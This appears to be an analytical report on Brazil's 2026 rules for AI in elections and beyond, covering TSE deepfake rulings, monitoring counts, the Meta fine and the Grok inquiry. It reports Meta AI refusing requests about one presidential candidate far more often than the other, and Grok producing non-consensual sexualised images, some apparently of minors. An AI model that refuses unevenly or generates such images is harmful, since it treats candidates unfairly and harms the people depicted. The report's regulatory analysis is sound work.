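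On 14 August, *O que esperar do veredicto do TSE sobre o uso de deepfakes* (Fuzeira, 2026) reported that the judges were still divided on the reach of the ban and unsure which penalties to impose. Four days later, Nunes Marques called them to a meeting to agree on an approach before they decided the campaign's first deepfake cases. They met in private and made no official statement, according to *TSE debate combate a deepfake nas eleições* (Richter, 2026). On 27 August, the court put the Bolsonaro video on its agenda for the following Tuesday (*TSE pauta julgamento sobre deepfake de Bolsonaro para próxima terça*, O Dia, 2026).

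Judges in many countries discuss difficult cases in private, but the TSE also writes the rules it interprets. It must hold a public hearing and meet a March deadline to issue a new resolution, but not to change a rule's meaning through a judgment. Campaigns learned of the new definition in September, without a chance to comment on it beforehand.

### The order against Lindbergh Farias

On 14 August, while the judges were still divided about the Bolsonaro video, they were unanimous about another one. Lindbergh Farias, a PT deputy, had posted it on Instagram on 13 June. It showed a football match between "Lula's team" and its opponents, with realistic images of Lula, Farias and Flávio Bolsonaro. The caption claimed that Lula was thrashing a family of gangsters on public security. This time the complaint came from the PL, which counted 30,600 views on a profile with about 727,000 followers.

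In the TSE's *Referendo na Medida Liminar na Representação nº 0601093-32.2026.6.00.0000* (2026), the full court upheld an urgent order that André Mendonça had granted. In his reasons, Mendonça wrote that political criticism deserves strong protection even when harsh or unpleasant, and that satire and sporting metaphors are normal in a campaign. A general remark that a politician tolerates crime may count as opinion, but a claim that he took money from a gang needs some factual support.

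Mendonça objected to the realistic images because the video had no clear AI notice. He reasoned that they did not look like caricatures or crude fakes, and that even a joke can mislead some viewers because people watch short videos quickly and out of context. He ordered Instagram to remove the post within 24 hours and barred Farias from reposting it without a label.

The PL had also asked for the platform to automatically block copies by their hash, a digital fingerprint of a file, and for the court to warn other platforms. Mendonça refused because a general block could also catch journalism and legitimate comment on the dispute. The PL could later submit the addresses of specific copies.

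Floriano de Azevedo Marques voted for the order but gave a second reason. In his view, the video also broke the deepfake ban, which is "objective" and requires no evidence that anyone might believe the content. He argued that inventing speech for a person is a falsehood even if it helps that person, because voters should decide based on things that happened.

The court unanimously agreed to remove the post but did not agree on what the deepfake ban prohibited. Mendonça's order lets Farias post the same video again with a label. Floriano held that the video was a deepfake, which would make it unlawful even with a label.

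A comparison with the convention video makes the later ruling look less consistent. Farias posted his video in June, two months before the official campaign, and the court treated it as early electoral advertising. The PL streamed its video in late July, but four of the same seven judges decided that it was not advertising. Only the PL had labelled its video, but the majority in September relied on the intended audience, not the label.

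### The votes of 1 September

The TSE rejected the federation's urgent request by four votes to three. According to Meio News' *TSE decide que só IA com elevado nível de realidade é irregular* (2026), Mendonça, Dias Toffoli and Antonio Carlos Ferreira joined Nunes Marques, who was in charge of the case. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, Floriano de Azevedo Marques and Estela Aranha dissented.

Nunes Marques described the convention as a closed event, although it was streamed. Abrão (2026), in *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio por vídeo de Bolsonaro*, quotes his argument that support addressed to party members is not necessarily advertising addressed to voters. He also saw no attempt to get around electoral law. Terra's *TSE define critérios para deepfake em campanha, mas não vê ilícito* (2026) reports the three dissenters' reply that even if the video was lawful inside the convention, it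 became unlawful once the party showed it live on social media.

The court decided by five votes to two that the deepfake ban applies only to electoral advertising. Aranha voted with the majority on this point, while Villas Bôas Cueva and Floriano dissented. AP (2026) instead links the 5–2 vote to the new definition of a deepfake. The two accounts are probably compatible, because Terra names the same two judges as opponents of the definition. Villas Bôas Cueva thought it was enough for content to be synthetic and meant to harm or favour a candidacy, however unrealistic it looked. Floriano held that the resolution already banned deepfakes broadly.

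The 2024 resolution had extended the ban to political content outside the campaign period. After this vote, the ban covers a deepfake posted a year before an election only if a court classes it as early advertising. This gives comedians and broadcasters more freedom, since the ban no longer covers sketches that don't seek votes. The change also gives parties a reason to present their videos as internal communication.

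In the third vote, again 4–3, the court ruled that streaming a party convention online does not automatically turn a speech of support into early advertising. Judges must consider the content, language, intended audience and context. This rule is reasonable for ordinary speeches, because parties choose their candidates at conventions and speakers naturally praise them there. A stricter rule would discourage parties from letting the public watch.

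The rule fits the Bolsonaro video less well. A live speaker at least addresses the people in the room, whereas the PL prepared this speech in advance for an event it planned to stream. The minority had the better argument, since anyone could watch the message on YouTube and its main claim was that Brazil's future was "Flávio Bolsonaro president".

The exemption for conventions had little further use in 2026, because parties had held them by September. It also does not clearly cover clips. If a campaign cuts the endorsement out of the stream and posts it on the candidate's own profile, the audience and context are different, so a judge could class the clip as advertising even though the stream was lawful.

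### What now counts as a deepfake

Under the new test, AI content in an electoral advertisement is a deepfake if it is realistic enough to simulate a real recording and its purpose is to create, reproduce or alter the image, voice or statement of a living, dead or fictitious person. Nunes Marques's listed exclusions include stylised avatars, drawings and caricatures that do not look real, corrections to image or sound quality, jingles and logos.

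The result of this test depends mostly on realism, because anyone who clones a voice intends to reproduce it. The table compares the test with the TSE's reading in the Fortaleza case of May 2026, when the court upheld a fine over a video that used AI to make foreign celebrities appear to endorse a candidate for mayor.

| Material in an electoral advertisement | Reading of May 2026 | Test of September 2026 |
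|---|---|---|
| Cartoon that speaks in an imitation of the candidate's voice | Deepfake | Not a deepfake unless the voice alone could pass for a recording |
| Labelled, realistic clone of the candidate | Deepfake | Deepfake, on the better reading |
| Realistic clone of a dead politician's voice | Deepfake | Deepfake |
| Celebrities with crudely altered speech | Deepfake | Probably not a deepfake |
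| Realistic narrator who does not exist | Deepfake on a literal reading | Deepfake on a literal reading |

The ban no longer covers an obvious cartoon of a candidate, though the campaign must still label it and keep it out of free television time. The ban applies to voices as well as images, so a cartoon with a perfect copy of the candidate's voice might still contain a deepfake, especially if someone shares the audio separately.

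Suppose a candidate with a sore throat has AI read her own speech in her own voice, with a notice at the start. On the better reading of the ban, judges should assess the realism of the voice itself, so the advertisement is a deepfake despite its notice. Terra describes the necessary realism as enough to confuse voters, which would make the advertisement legal if the test is whether a voter who has just heard the notice is confused. But the ban would then add almost nothing to the labelling rule, which already makes unlabelled AI content illegal. The clause on permission would also be pointless if disclosure were enough.

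The same reasoning applies to the AI video of Bolsonaro. If the PL had used the labelled video in an advertisement after 16 August, it could not have relied on a convention, and the court would have had to decide whether a spoken notice matters. The majority avoided that decision by finding that the video was not advertising.

A party might clone the voice of a president who died decades ago and use it to praise a candidate for governor. No sensible voter would believe that he recorded the message. The test would still cover the clip, because it expressly includes dead people and depends on whether the clip resembles a real recording, not on whether the event was possible. His family's consent would make no difference.

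The new test still covers realistic narrators who do not exist, because the judges kept the phrase "fictitious person" instead of limiting the definition to identifiable people.

### Four months after Fortaleza

In May the TSE had upheld the fine against the Fortaleza candidate, Evandro Leitão, without requiring proof that his video could mislead a voter. In September it adopted a realism condition much like the one he had proposed.

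The two decisions are compatible only if realism means likeness to a real recording. A judge can assess that likeness without asking whether voters believed the message, so the ban remains "objective" and only the definition of a deepfake has changed. If realism means a capacity to confuse voters, as in Terra's account, the court now demands something that it expressly refused to demand in May.

Leitão might still have been punished under the new test. His fine was based on the deepfake ban, but the complaint also accused him of hiding the use of AI, which remains a violation even when the content is too crude to be a deepfake.

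Terra reports that the new definition took effect immediately. That could be challenged, because the Supreme Court held in 2012 that when the TSE changes its case law during an election, the change should apply only from the next election. The TSE can reply that it was settling a point on which its judges had been divided, not reversing itself, but its unanimous ruling in May makes that reply less convincing. Still, a politician who benefits from a narrower ban has no reason to raise the issue.

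### One new judge

Only one of the seven judges changed between the two rulings. Cármen Lúcia, who presided in May, had left by August, and Toffoli had joined. Nunes Marques had taken over as president. He is the first Bolsonaro appointee to lead the court, according to The Rio Times' *Nunes Marques Leads Brazil Electoral Court Before 2026 Vote*.

Cármen Lúcia had called the 2024 ban "absolute". If she had still been in Toffoli's place and had voted consistently with that view, both 4–3 votes would have been reversed, and the 5–2 vote would have become 4–3 with the same result. The change of membership therefore probably decided the outcome for Flávio's video. The limit to electoral advertising, and perhaps the new definition with it, would have passed anyway.

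It does not explain why Nunes Marques, Mendonça and Ferreira supported the broad reading in May and the narrow one in September. They may have paid less attention to the Fortaleza case, a dispute about a small fine that the court decided with a single written vote. A presidential candidate's video forced them to consider what the broad reading meant in practice. Nunes Marques could also have proposed a realism requirement in March, when he led the revision of the rules after a public hearing, months before anyone knew which candidate would benefit.

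The votes fit a disagreement about how far the ban should reach at least as well as they fit a partisan split. Bolsonaro nominated Nunes Marques and Mendonça to the Supreme Court, but Lula nominated Toffoli, who cast one of the four votes. The judges appointed by other presidents also joined Mendonça's order against Farias, which favoured Flávio.

The president's office has also gained influence beyond the president's vote. Souza's newspaper reported that the draft of Ordinance 463, on the platforms' compliance plans, mentioned the president or presidency of the TSE three times and the final version 13 times. The draft let the court request more information, order corrections to the plans and require technical audits. The final version gives these decisions to the president. A change of president can therefore affect how strictly the court supervises platforms even if the case law stays the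 same.

The court's members serve two-year terms, so one new judge could reverse either of the 4–3 votes before the 2028 local elections. To know whether a clone is lawful, campaign lawyers have to follow appointments to the court as well as the resolution.

### The other deepfake cases

More than 50 other cases could depend on the ruling, including some about videos that simulated political endorsements or presented made-up opinion polls, according to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026).

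The new test matters most for the fake endorsements. A complaint under the deepfake ban now fails unless a judge finds that the video is electoral advertising and could pass for a recording. The test may be irrelevant to an invented poll, because a chart with false numbers contains nobody's face or voice. A complaint about the chart has to rely on the separate ban on harmful falsehoods. If a realistic AI newsreader presents the chart, the deepfake ban could also apply.

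Lawyers can protect their clients by making several claims at once. A complaint that alleges a deepfake, a missing label and a false statement can succeed even if the judge finds the video too crude to deceive. The Farias order shows that a missing label alone can be enough to have a realistic video removed.

The realism requirement also brings back a problem that the May ruling had removed. In 2024 a regional court treated one crude fake as harmless humour and another as something voters might believe. The TSE may now find such inconsistencies difficult to correct. In the type of appeal that brought the Fortaleza case to Brasília, the court cannot re-examine facts, and whether a voice sounds real is largely a question of fact. Two regional courts could reach opposite conclusions about similar videos, and both decisions could stand. Cases about the presidential race don't have this problem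 because they start at the TSE.

One of those came three weeks after the ruling. TARDE's *TSE manda apagar vídeo de Flávio Bolsonaro que associa Lulinha a desvios* (2026) reported on 22 September that the court had ordered Flávio to remove a deepfake video or pay a fine. The video linked Lula's son, known as Lulinha, to the theft of money from the social security agency. The order shows that winning the case over the convention video had not left Flávio free to use AI however he liked. It is weaker evidence of how much the September test changed, because a realistic video attacking a rival's family would also have broken the ban under the May reading.

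## What was measured in the October 2026 elections

The first round on 4 October 2026 sent Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro to a presidential run-off on 25 October. These were the first general elections under the TSE's AI rules. Journalists, fact-checkers and researchers counted lawsuits, court decisions and AI-made posts. Their figures show how people used AI, how often they labelled it and how often campaigns went to court. The figures are much less useful for judging whether AI content changed anyone's vote or how much of it the rules prevented.

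### Lawsuits and court decisions

By 21 October, four days before the run-off, the TSE had registered 804 lawsuits about technology in the presidential race, according to Meio News' *TSE bate recorde e contabiliza mais de 800 ações na reta final* (2026). That is more than double the total for either 2022 (325) or 2018 (388). Meio News does not say what made a lawsuit count as "about technology", or whether the earlier totals stop at the same point in the campaign. The category is also wider than AI, since it seems to include disputes over WhatsApp and other online campaigning.

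The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how much false content is online. Lawsuits fell between 2018 and 2022, although in October 2022 the TSE was receiving about 500 reports of disinformation a day. In 2026 campaigns also had more rules to sue over, including the blackout period and the new platform duties, so lawsuits could have risen even if candidates behaved no worse.

One lawsuit can also cover many posts. On 21 October, Nunes Marques suspended posts attacking Lula's campaign after the campaign complained about artificial content on 32 profiles (Agência Brasil, *Nunes Marques suspende postagens ilegais contra campanha de Lula*, 2026).

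The elections and technology observatory at the law school IDP, working with the legal search company Jusbrasil, found 403 electoral court decisions about deepfakes since 2020, according to Correio do Povo's *Decisões sobre deepfakes na Justiça Eleitoral crescem 356% em 2026* (2026). The 356% increase in the headline is hard to interpret without knowing which year it is compared with. If that year is 2025, which had no regular elections, much of the rise reflects the electoral calendar. A comparison with 2024 would be more informative, though that year's elections were municipal and involved far more races.

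If the base is any earlier part of the same series, at most about 330 of the 403 decisions are from 2026. Leite and Azeredo's 310 regional decisions from 2024 came from a search with different criteria, so the two totals do not show a trend. The 403 decisions are also not a count of violations, because a court can decide that a video is lawful.

Agência Brasil had reported a sharp rise in AI-made fakes for 2025, so the courts may simply have had more AI content to deal with.

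### AI posts and missing labels

Two groups monitored the posts themselves. The observatory of AI in the elections, which had also followed the 2024 campaign, covered the months before the official campaign. *Flávio e PL lideram uso indevido de IA, diz observatório* (Balduino, 2026) reports its results. The fact-checking organisation Observatório Lupa followed the official campaign through a project called VigIA. Three news reports give its running totals: Agência Brasil's *Levantamento aponta uso de IA sem identificação por candidatos* (2026), Meio News' *Deepfakes circulam nas redes durante campanha eleitoral mesmo com proibição* (2026) and The Rio Times' *Brazil Study Finds 1,423 AI Election Posts* (2026).

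| Period in 2026 | Monitor | AI items found | Labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January–16 August | Observatory of AI in the elections | 413 | Almost two in three unlabelled |
| 16–26 August | Lupa | 282 | None of the 37 on official accounts labelled |
| First 40 days of the campaign | Lupa | 920 | 60% unlabelled |
| 16 August–24 October | Lupa | 1,423 | 54% unlabelled |

Lupa's figures appear to be cumulative, so the later rows include the earlier ones. If Lupa used the same criteria throughout, it added 503 items after the first 40 days, and a little over half of these had labels, compared with 40% before. Labelling may therefore have improved during the campaign, or Lupa may have found more labelled posts because they are easier to find.

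The pace of discovery also slowed, from about 23 items a day to about 17, although Agência Brasil's *Mesmo proibidos, deepfakes tomam conta das redes antes da eleição* (2026) described deepfakes as taking over social networks. The run-off involved far fewer candidates than the first round, so the slower pace does not mean that campaigns had become more careful.

None of these totals measures the share of campaign posts that used AI. Lupa's first count began with 314 posts that already looked suspicious, and 282 of them (90%) involved AI. The rate among all posts could still be very low.

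Of the 920 items, 554 were deepfakes, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Deepfakes dominam publicações com IA nas eleições, aponta Lupa* (2026), but not all of them necessarily broke the rules. In Agência Brasil's account of the first count, deepfakes are artificial pieces that simulate a real person's appearance, voice or identity. Since September the TSE has also required that the content be electoral advertising and realistic enough to pass for a recording. Lupa could therefore count a comedian's cartoon of Lula as a deepfake even if the court considered it lawful. Such cases appear to be common, since the observatory classed 250 of its 413 items as satire. But some of the 371 labelled items may have been illegal, because labelling a deepfake does not make it lawful.

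The 37 unlabelled items on official accounts are better evidence of rule-breaking. Cristina Tardáguila, Lupa's founder, pointed out that candidates and parties, unlike anonymous users, have a duty to tell voters when they use AI. Some of the 37 could still fall under an exemption, for example if AI only improved the picture quality. They made up only about 13% of the items in that first count. Ordinary users, who have no candidacy to lose, posted a large share of the 920.

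Lula appeared in 115 items in the first count and Flávio Bolsonaro in 56. *A enxurrada de deepfakes de Lula e Flávio Bolsonaro no primeiro turno* (Caniato, 2026) reported that they were still the main targets just before the first round. Lupa recorded 202 cases on Facebook and 62 on Instagram, but these numbers may partly reflect where its staff looked. Verificado's *Cómo la inteligencia artificial está influyendo en la desinformación electoral en Brasil* (2026) reported that the most common use of AI in the campaign was to fake endorsements of candidates, and that some of these videos had millions of views. View counts measure exposure at best, because they don't show how many different people watched a video or whether they believed it.

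The observatory also found 18 AI-generated profiles of political personalities who do not exist, active between January 2025 and April 2026, according to Anchor Change's *The opposite of America's AI problem is happening in Brazil*, a newsletter by a former Facebook employee. Eleven did not disclose that they were AI, and 14 spread misleading claims about politicians or democratic institutions. At least seven did both. The list ends four months before the official campaign, so it does not cover what happened to such profiles in October. Under the 2026 rules, a judge could not have removed a profile only because it was fake and misleading.

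### Did the rules prevent anything?

The monitors counted content that people posted despite the rules, so their data leave out any video that a campaign decided not to make. Anchor Change similarly noted in June that there is no controlled experiment to compare Brazil's results with. The 2024 campaign is a poor substitute because AI tools had improved greatly by 2026 and different offices were at stake.

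According to a figure cited by Anchor Change, 51.6% of Brazilian voters named the TSE as the body responsible for policing AI in the election, more than named the federal government, the platforms or citizens themselves. This suggests that the court was visible, which matters because people are more likely to obey a rule if they expect someone to enforce it. However, voters can know which body enforces the rules without knowing what the rules are.

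The blackout offers a better test than the campaign totals because it starts a new prohibition at a known hour. Researchers could count new AI images of candidates each day and compare them with AI material that remains legal, such as landscapes and invented narrators. If only the candidate images fell sharply on the Thursday before the vote, the rule would be a likely reason. Researchers would need to know when each item first appeared, because posts from before the blackout may stay online. Lupa's total of 1,423, reported two days into the run-off blackout, covers everything since 16 August, so it cannot show how well people complied with it.

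The TSE itself asked one company, Meta, about the blackout. One of the 17 instructions it gave Meta during the campaign was to take down new synthetic content in the prohibited period and stop paid promotion on time. In November, the TSE ruled that Meta had not proved it switched off the promotion. The ruling's summary of which orders Meta fulfilled has no separate entry for the synthetic content.

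### What Meta's records revealed

The same ruling includes figures from Meta's own data, which outside monitors could not have collected. Before the company made corrections, its chatbot, Meta AI, had refused 24.7% of requests about one presidential candidate and 98.1% of requests about the other. The court had ordered Meta to apply the same criterion to both candidates and concluded that it had only partly complied.

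The gap is large, but its political effect depends on what users were asking for. The higher refusal rate put a candidate at a disadvantage if most users wanted information about that candidate's plans, but protected the candidate if most wanted insulting images. A filter that recognised one candidate's name more reliably than the other's could have caused the difference without anyone at Meta intending it.

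In June, Anchor Change was waiting to see whether the TSE would take "a single enforcement action against an AI company". The Meta case comes close, since the court ordered changes to a chatbot and considered incomplete compliance when it set the fine. But the order dealt with unequal treatment of two candidates and did not enforce the ban on ranking candidates, which the audits earlier in the year had found chatbots breaking.

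Meta also finished checking 255 suspected fake profiles after the deadline. About a fifth of the records in its report on suspended advertisements were incomplete. Meta never delivered a separate report on its corrective measures, which was due within 48 hours, and the court refused to accept a general report filed after the run-off as a substitute.

An electoral complaint does not allow expert examination or complex technical evidence, so the judges checked Meta's compliance by reading documents, some of them confidential. Nobody tested the recommendation system itself. Where the court considers an instruction fulfilled, it is because the judges found Meta's documents convincing.

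*TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisão nas eleições* (Richter, 2026) reports that Angelo Longo Ferraro, a lawyer for Lula's coalition, argued that Meta called everything an error but could not explain why the errors affected only one side. Meta called the accusation of favouritism false and said that outside studies of its networks did not account for repeated views or differences between the campaigns' digital strategies. The court will continue to investigate whether Meta favoured anyone, with no date for a final judgment.

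The TSE fined Meta R$7.5 million 16 days after the run-off. Bellizze, the judge in charge of the case, rejected an additional penalty for disrespecting the court, according to *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir ordens sobre campanhas* (Macia, 2026). The fine may make Meta respond faster at the next election, but it could not restore any audience either candidate lost in October.

### Whose WhatsApp channel is it?

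There was also a dispute during the run-off over WhatsApp channels, which let an administrator broadcast messages to any number of followers. Meio News reported that the TSE was struggling to define when a channel counts as linked to a campaign. The exemption for private messages probably does not cover public channels, because anyone can follow them, so the AI rules apply to their content. The dispute is about who is responsible for that content.

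Suppose a supporter runs a channel with 200,000 followers. The campaign's video team sends him unlabelled AI clips, and he posts them an hour before they appear anywhere else. If the channel counts as the campaign's, the missing labels are the campaign's own violations, and many of them could support an abuse-of-power action. If it counts as the supporter's, he faces the ordinary fine, and the candidate is fined only if the complainant proves that the candidate knew of the posts.

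The name on the account is a weak test, because a campaign can ask a volunteer to open the channel. It would make more sense to look at who pays the administrator, who supplies the material and whether the candidate's official profiles advertise the link. But if the test is too loose, candidates would have to answer for supporters they have never met, and an opponent could open a channel in a candidate's name and fill it with illegal videos.

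Proving coordination requires messages, payment records and witnesses, which suits the slow abuse-of-power action better than a fast complaint.

### Twelve cases that may wait until 2030

By late October, the TSE's inspector-general, Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, who oversees these actions, had allowed 12 of them to proceed. Meio News reports that they concern possible abuse of political power, economic power or authority, and does not link any of them to AI. Allowing a case to proceed is not a finding of wrongdoing.

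Lawyers connected to the campaigns expect judgments closer to the 2030 elections. They know the cases, but some of them represent people who would benefit from delay. The court has ruled faster before. It barred Jair Bolsonaro from office in June 2023, about eight months after the 2022 election. It took until June 2017 to decide the case over the 2014 presidential election, when it rejected the claims by four votes to three. A judgment in 2030 would take much longer than either, and well over the one year that the Elections Law treats as reasonable.

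Such a delay removes most of the penalty for the winner of an election. A president who takes office in January 2027 and is convicted in August 2030 will have governed for more than three and a half years of a four-year term. Judges may also reasonably hesitate to remove a president so late. If the president and vice-president both leave office in the last two years of a term, the Constitution has Congress choose their successors, so the judges would be replacing the voters' choice with the legislature's for a few months.

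Delay also weakens the ban on running for office, though by less. The eight years run from the election in which the abuse took place, so a conviction in August 2030 would leave only about half of them. It would still keep the politician off the ballot that October, but a conviction in November would come too late to do so. A president finishing a second consecutive term could not run in 2030 anyway.

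A defeated candidate has no mandate to lose, so the only threat to him is the ban on running for office. A conviction in 2027 would keep him out of the 2028 municipal elections and the 2030 general elections, but if the court waited until 2030, he could run for mayor in 2028.

Most of the judges will also have changed by then, because the TSE's members serve short terms. If any of the 12 cases involves a deepfake, the new judges will have to apply a definition that their predecessors disagreed about in September 2026.

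Even a slow abuse action can have some effect, because judges can order the conduct to stop while the case is pending, and an open case may worry donors and allies. The 12 cases include only those before the TSE, which hears abuse actions about the presidential race. Actions against governors and deputies begin in the regional courts and may finish sooner. But a presidential campaign deciding whether to publish a forged video in the last week would get any benefit within days. Its nearer risks are a removal order and a fine it can easily afford, while loss of office is uncertain and perhaps four years away.

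## AI harms outside elections and the bodies that deal with them

The TSE's 2026 rules forbid AI services from making sexual images of candidates but do not protect private individuals, such as teachers and schoolgirls. Outside election campaigns, the data protection authority (ANPD) acted most visibly on AI in 2026, often together with consumer officials and prosecutors. The ANPD became a regulatory agency only in September 2025, through a provisional measure that Congress turned into law the following February, according to its *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado*.

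### The Grok case

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. According to the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group cited in *X Tried to Sidestep Brazil's Inquiry on AI Deepfakes* (Dias, 2026), Grok produced more than 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, 23,000 of which appeared to show minors.

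The ANPD received complaints from the federal deputy Erika Hilton, the consumer group Idec, the children's rights organisation Instituto Alana and the presidency's communication secretariat. It had to decide whether data protection law applies to images of events that never happened. In a technical note, the ANPD (2026) reasoned that synthetic content is personal data whenever it refers to an identifiable person. Producing it is therefore data processing, which needs a legal basis, and the agency found none for sexual images made without consent. People do not post ordinary photographs to supply material for pornography. The same reasoning applies to people who have never used X, and it could extend the ANPD's authority to most AI images of real people, including deepfakes of candidates.

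ANPD staff tested free versions of the image tools between 9 and 16 January, using pictures of a colleague and no images of children. In one test, they asked for explicit nudes of a specific person without uploading a photograph. Grok generated the images but blurred them, blocked the download and did not remove the blur when asked. Some safeguards worked, but the agency concluded from all its tests that X's measures were insufficient.

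On 20 January the MPF, Senacon and ANPD issued a joint recommendation to X's Brazilian company. Each relied on its own powers: the MPF on federal prosecutors' constitutional duty to defend collective rights, Senacon, the Justice Ministry's consumer secretariat, on the Consumer Protection Code, and the ANPD on data protection law. They asked X to:

- stop Grok immediately from generating sexualised images, video or audio of minors, or of identifiable adults without their permission;
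- set up procedures within 30 days to find and delete such material already on X;
- enforce its existing policies against non-consensual nudity and child exploitation.

The Supreme Court's 2025 ruling on platforms had left open who is liable for what a company's own chatbot produces. The three bodies also addressed this question, arguing that X was a co-author of the images because its tool made them at users' request. If that is right, X cannot use the Marco Civil's protection for companies that host other people's posts. As a fallback, the three bodies cited the duty of care from the 2025 ruling.

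X Brasil replied that it was legally separate from X Corp and from xAI, which operates Grok, and that it had no technical or legal means to intervene. It also described the @Grok profile as an account like any other. Mariana Valente, a law professor, told Dias that Brazilian courts had long rejected the separate-companies argument. X reported removing 5,300 posts, suspending 730 accounts and introducing a worldwide block on 20 January. According to Dias, Reuters reporters submitted pictures of themselves in two periods in January, the second after the block, and obtained sexualised images in 29 of 43 attempts.

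Idec compared the January recommendation to "sending a polite letter to a forest fire". On 11 February the authorities followed it with orders. Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority, Federal Public Prosecutor's Office and National Consumer Secretariat* records that the ANPD and Senacon ordered X to stop the images and document its corrections within five business days, while the MPF required monthly reports. The authorities warned of daily fines and lawsuits if the problem continued. In late August, seven months after the recommendation, the ANPD still listed Grok as under inspection.

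### The two-hour rule

On 20 May 2026 President Lula signed two decrees that apply to online services generally and took effect in July. The one on women's safety, Presidência da República's *Decreto nº 12.976, de 20 de maio de 2026* (2026), requires a service to take down intimate content within two hours of a notice from the victim or someone acting for her, including her lawyer, a public defender, a prosecutor or the police. The definition of intimate content includes images, audio and text made wholly or partly with AI. The service must also mark the file digitally so it can block new uploads, although the details depend on further regulation.

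The decree adds a fixed deadline to the Marco Civil's rule on intimate images and makes clear that the rule covers fakes. Tech Policy Press' *Brazil Moves to Increase Citizens' Security Online* explains that the deadline is short because people make more copies the longer an image stays up. Until the ANPD writes detailed rules, services have six hours to respond to notices about other manifestly illegal violence against women and 24 hours for less obvious cases.

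Article 9 forbids online services to generate or alter intimate content of a third party with AI, and Article 10 requires AI services to block requests for such content. Article 9 does not mention consent, so read literally it bans a service from making an intimate image of an adult performer who has licensed her likeness. The word "victim" in the same article, however, suggests a narrower aim.

The companion decree, Presidência da República's *Decreto nº 12.975, de 20 de maio de 2026* (2026), turns much of the Supreme Court's 2025 ruling into administrative duties and requires online services to manage the risks of serious crimes on their networks. The ANPD enforces both decrees. It cannot order a platform to remove an individual post, because its task is to judge whether the company's system works. A woman whose notice goes unanswered for two hours can report the company to the ANPD but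 may still need a judge to get the image removed.

A candidate can use both sets of rules. If someone posts a fake nude of her in September, notifying the platform under the decree should be faster than suing in the electoral courts, where a removal order must give the platform at least 24 hours to comply. The decree also does not require her to prove a connection with the election.

Like the TSE's resolutions, the decrees raise the legal question of whether they add detail to a law or create new duties. The two-hour deadline adds detail to an existing duty to remove intimate images. The ban on generating such images is harder to derive from the Marco Civil, which Congress wrote for services that transmit and host content. The Supreme Court's statement in June 2026 that the executive may regulate platforms' duties supports the removal rule more than the ban. The ANPD's January reasoning gives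 the ban a second basis in data protection law, at least for images of real people. Neither decree sets its own fines, so penalties must come from statutes, as they do for the TSE.

In August the ANPD began checking how companies were preparing. It selected the providers of ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, Copilot, Claude, DeepSeek and Perplexity, along with the Apple and Google app stores (ANPD, 2026). It left out Grok because that chatbot was already under inspection. It asked the stores for download numbers and developers' contact details for a list of apps that could make intimate images, including some with no other purpose. A second phase was to cover apps that account for at least 95% of downloads. In a parallel exercise, the agency questioned 11 social network and messaging companies (ANPD, 2026). Both exercises were due to finish by November. On 27 November Jornal de Brasília's *Brasil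 cobra plataformas para barrar criação de imagens de violência sexual infantil* (2026) reported that the ANPD, the Justice Ministry and the Federal Police were checking companies' safeguards against AI-made child abuse images, as reports of child sexual exploitation rose.

### Data, children, courts and professions

The ANPD's oldest powers come from the General Data Protection Law of 2018. It can order a company to delete data and fine it up to 2% of its Brazilian revenue, capped at R$50 million per violation. On 25 August the ANPD (2026) announced a fine of R$153.7 million against ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, for five violations involving children's data. The fine was about 20 times the one the TSE imposed on Meta in November. The case was about personal data rather than AI, and ByteDance could still appeal to the agency's board. It was also slow, since inspectors had described the irregularities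 in a technical note numbered in 2024.

The child protection statute ECA Digital (Law 15,211/2025) gave the ANPD a second area of responsibility. Since 17 March 2026, the statute has applied to any digital product that minors are likely to use, even if the company says it is for adults. It is not formally an AI law, but it covers chatbots, educational platforms and image generators, according to the law firm Mansur Murad in Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). Companies must design their products to reduce risks such as sexual exploitation, and the ANPD can fine those that do not. In June the agency began checking age verification on 18 pornographic sites that receive 98% of Brazil's traffic to such content, according to TeleSíntese's *ANPD inicia fiscalização de sites pornográficos para verificar controle de acesso* (2026).

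Taking on so many new tasks in one year has strained the agency's standing. Correio do Povo's *Após críticas, ANPD cria página para receber denúncias contra redes sociais* reports that it opened a page for complaints about apps after critics accused it of acting too slowly against Discord, a chat service. By law the agency makes its own decisions, although Presidência da República's *Decreto nº 12.881, de 18 de março de 2026* (2026) attaches it to the Ministry of Justice. In September, Machado da Costa's *Setor de tecnologia teme esvaziamento da ANPD na regulação das big techs* (2026) reported that technology companies feared a new initiative by that ministry would weaken the ANPD. The companies may prefer to answer to one regulator, so their concern does not necessarily show that the ANPD is strict.

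The National Council of Justice (CNJ), which has constitutional authority to oversee the judiciary's administration, regulates how judges and court staff use AI. Its Resolution 615/2025 requires courts to classify systems by risk, test them and keep them open to audit. Judges remain responsible for checking any decision that AI helped to draft. The rules also affect companies that sell AI to courts, but do not govern what those companies sell to other customers.

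Other bodies regulate AI within a profession or industry. TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026), a law firm's survey, describes three:

- The Federal Council of Medicine regulates doctors by statute, and the medical councils can suspend their right to practise. Its Resolution 2,454/2026, in force since 26 August, bars AI systems from communicating a diagnosis, prognosis or treatment decision directly to a patient. The doctor keeps the final decision.
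- Anatel, the telecommunications agency, licenses and fines operators under the telecommunications law. Article 40 of its general regulation, published in April 2025, requires those that use AI to follow eight principles, including non-discrimination and explainability.
- The securities commission (CVM) supervises the capital markets and can punish firms that break its rules. In July 2026 it created a division whose tasks include guidelines for advanced computing tools.

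These measures differ greatly in strength. The medical rule bars hospital software from doing certain things. Under Anatel's principles, a phone company has to work out for itself what "fairness" requires of a customer-service bot. The CVM's act reorganised the regulator itself and, according to TozziniFreire, imposed no AI duties on brokers.

### What remains uncovered

Brazilian law still has gaps where AI makes decisions about people or where the risk comes from the model itself. Existing laws address parts of these problems, usually after the harm has happened.

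| Subject | What applies now | What the AI bill would add |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Labour, data protection and anti-discrimination law | High-risk rules: impact assessment, bias tests, explanation and human review |
| Credit scoring | Data protection and consumer law | No high-risk duties, because the draft left credit off the list |
| Policing | Constitutional rights and criminal procedure; data protection law largely excludes public security | Ban on systems that predict crimes, and limits on live facial recognition |
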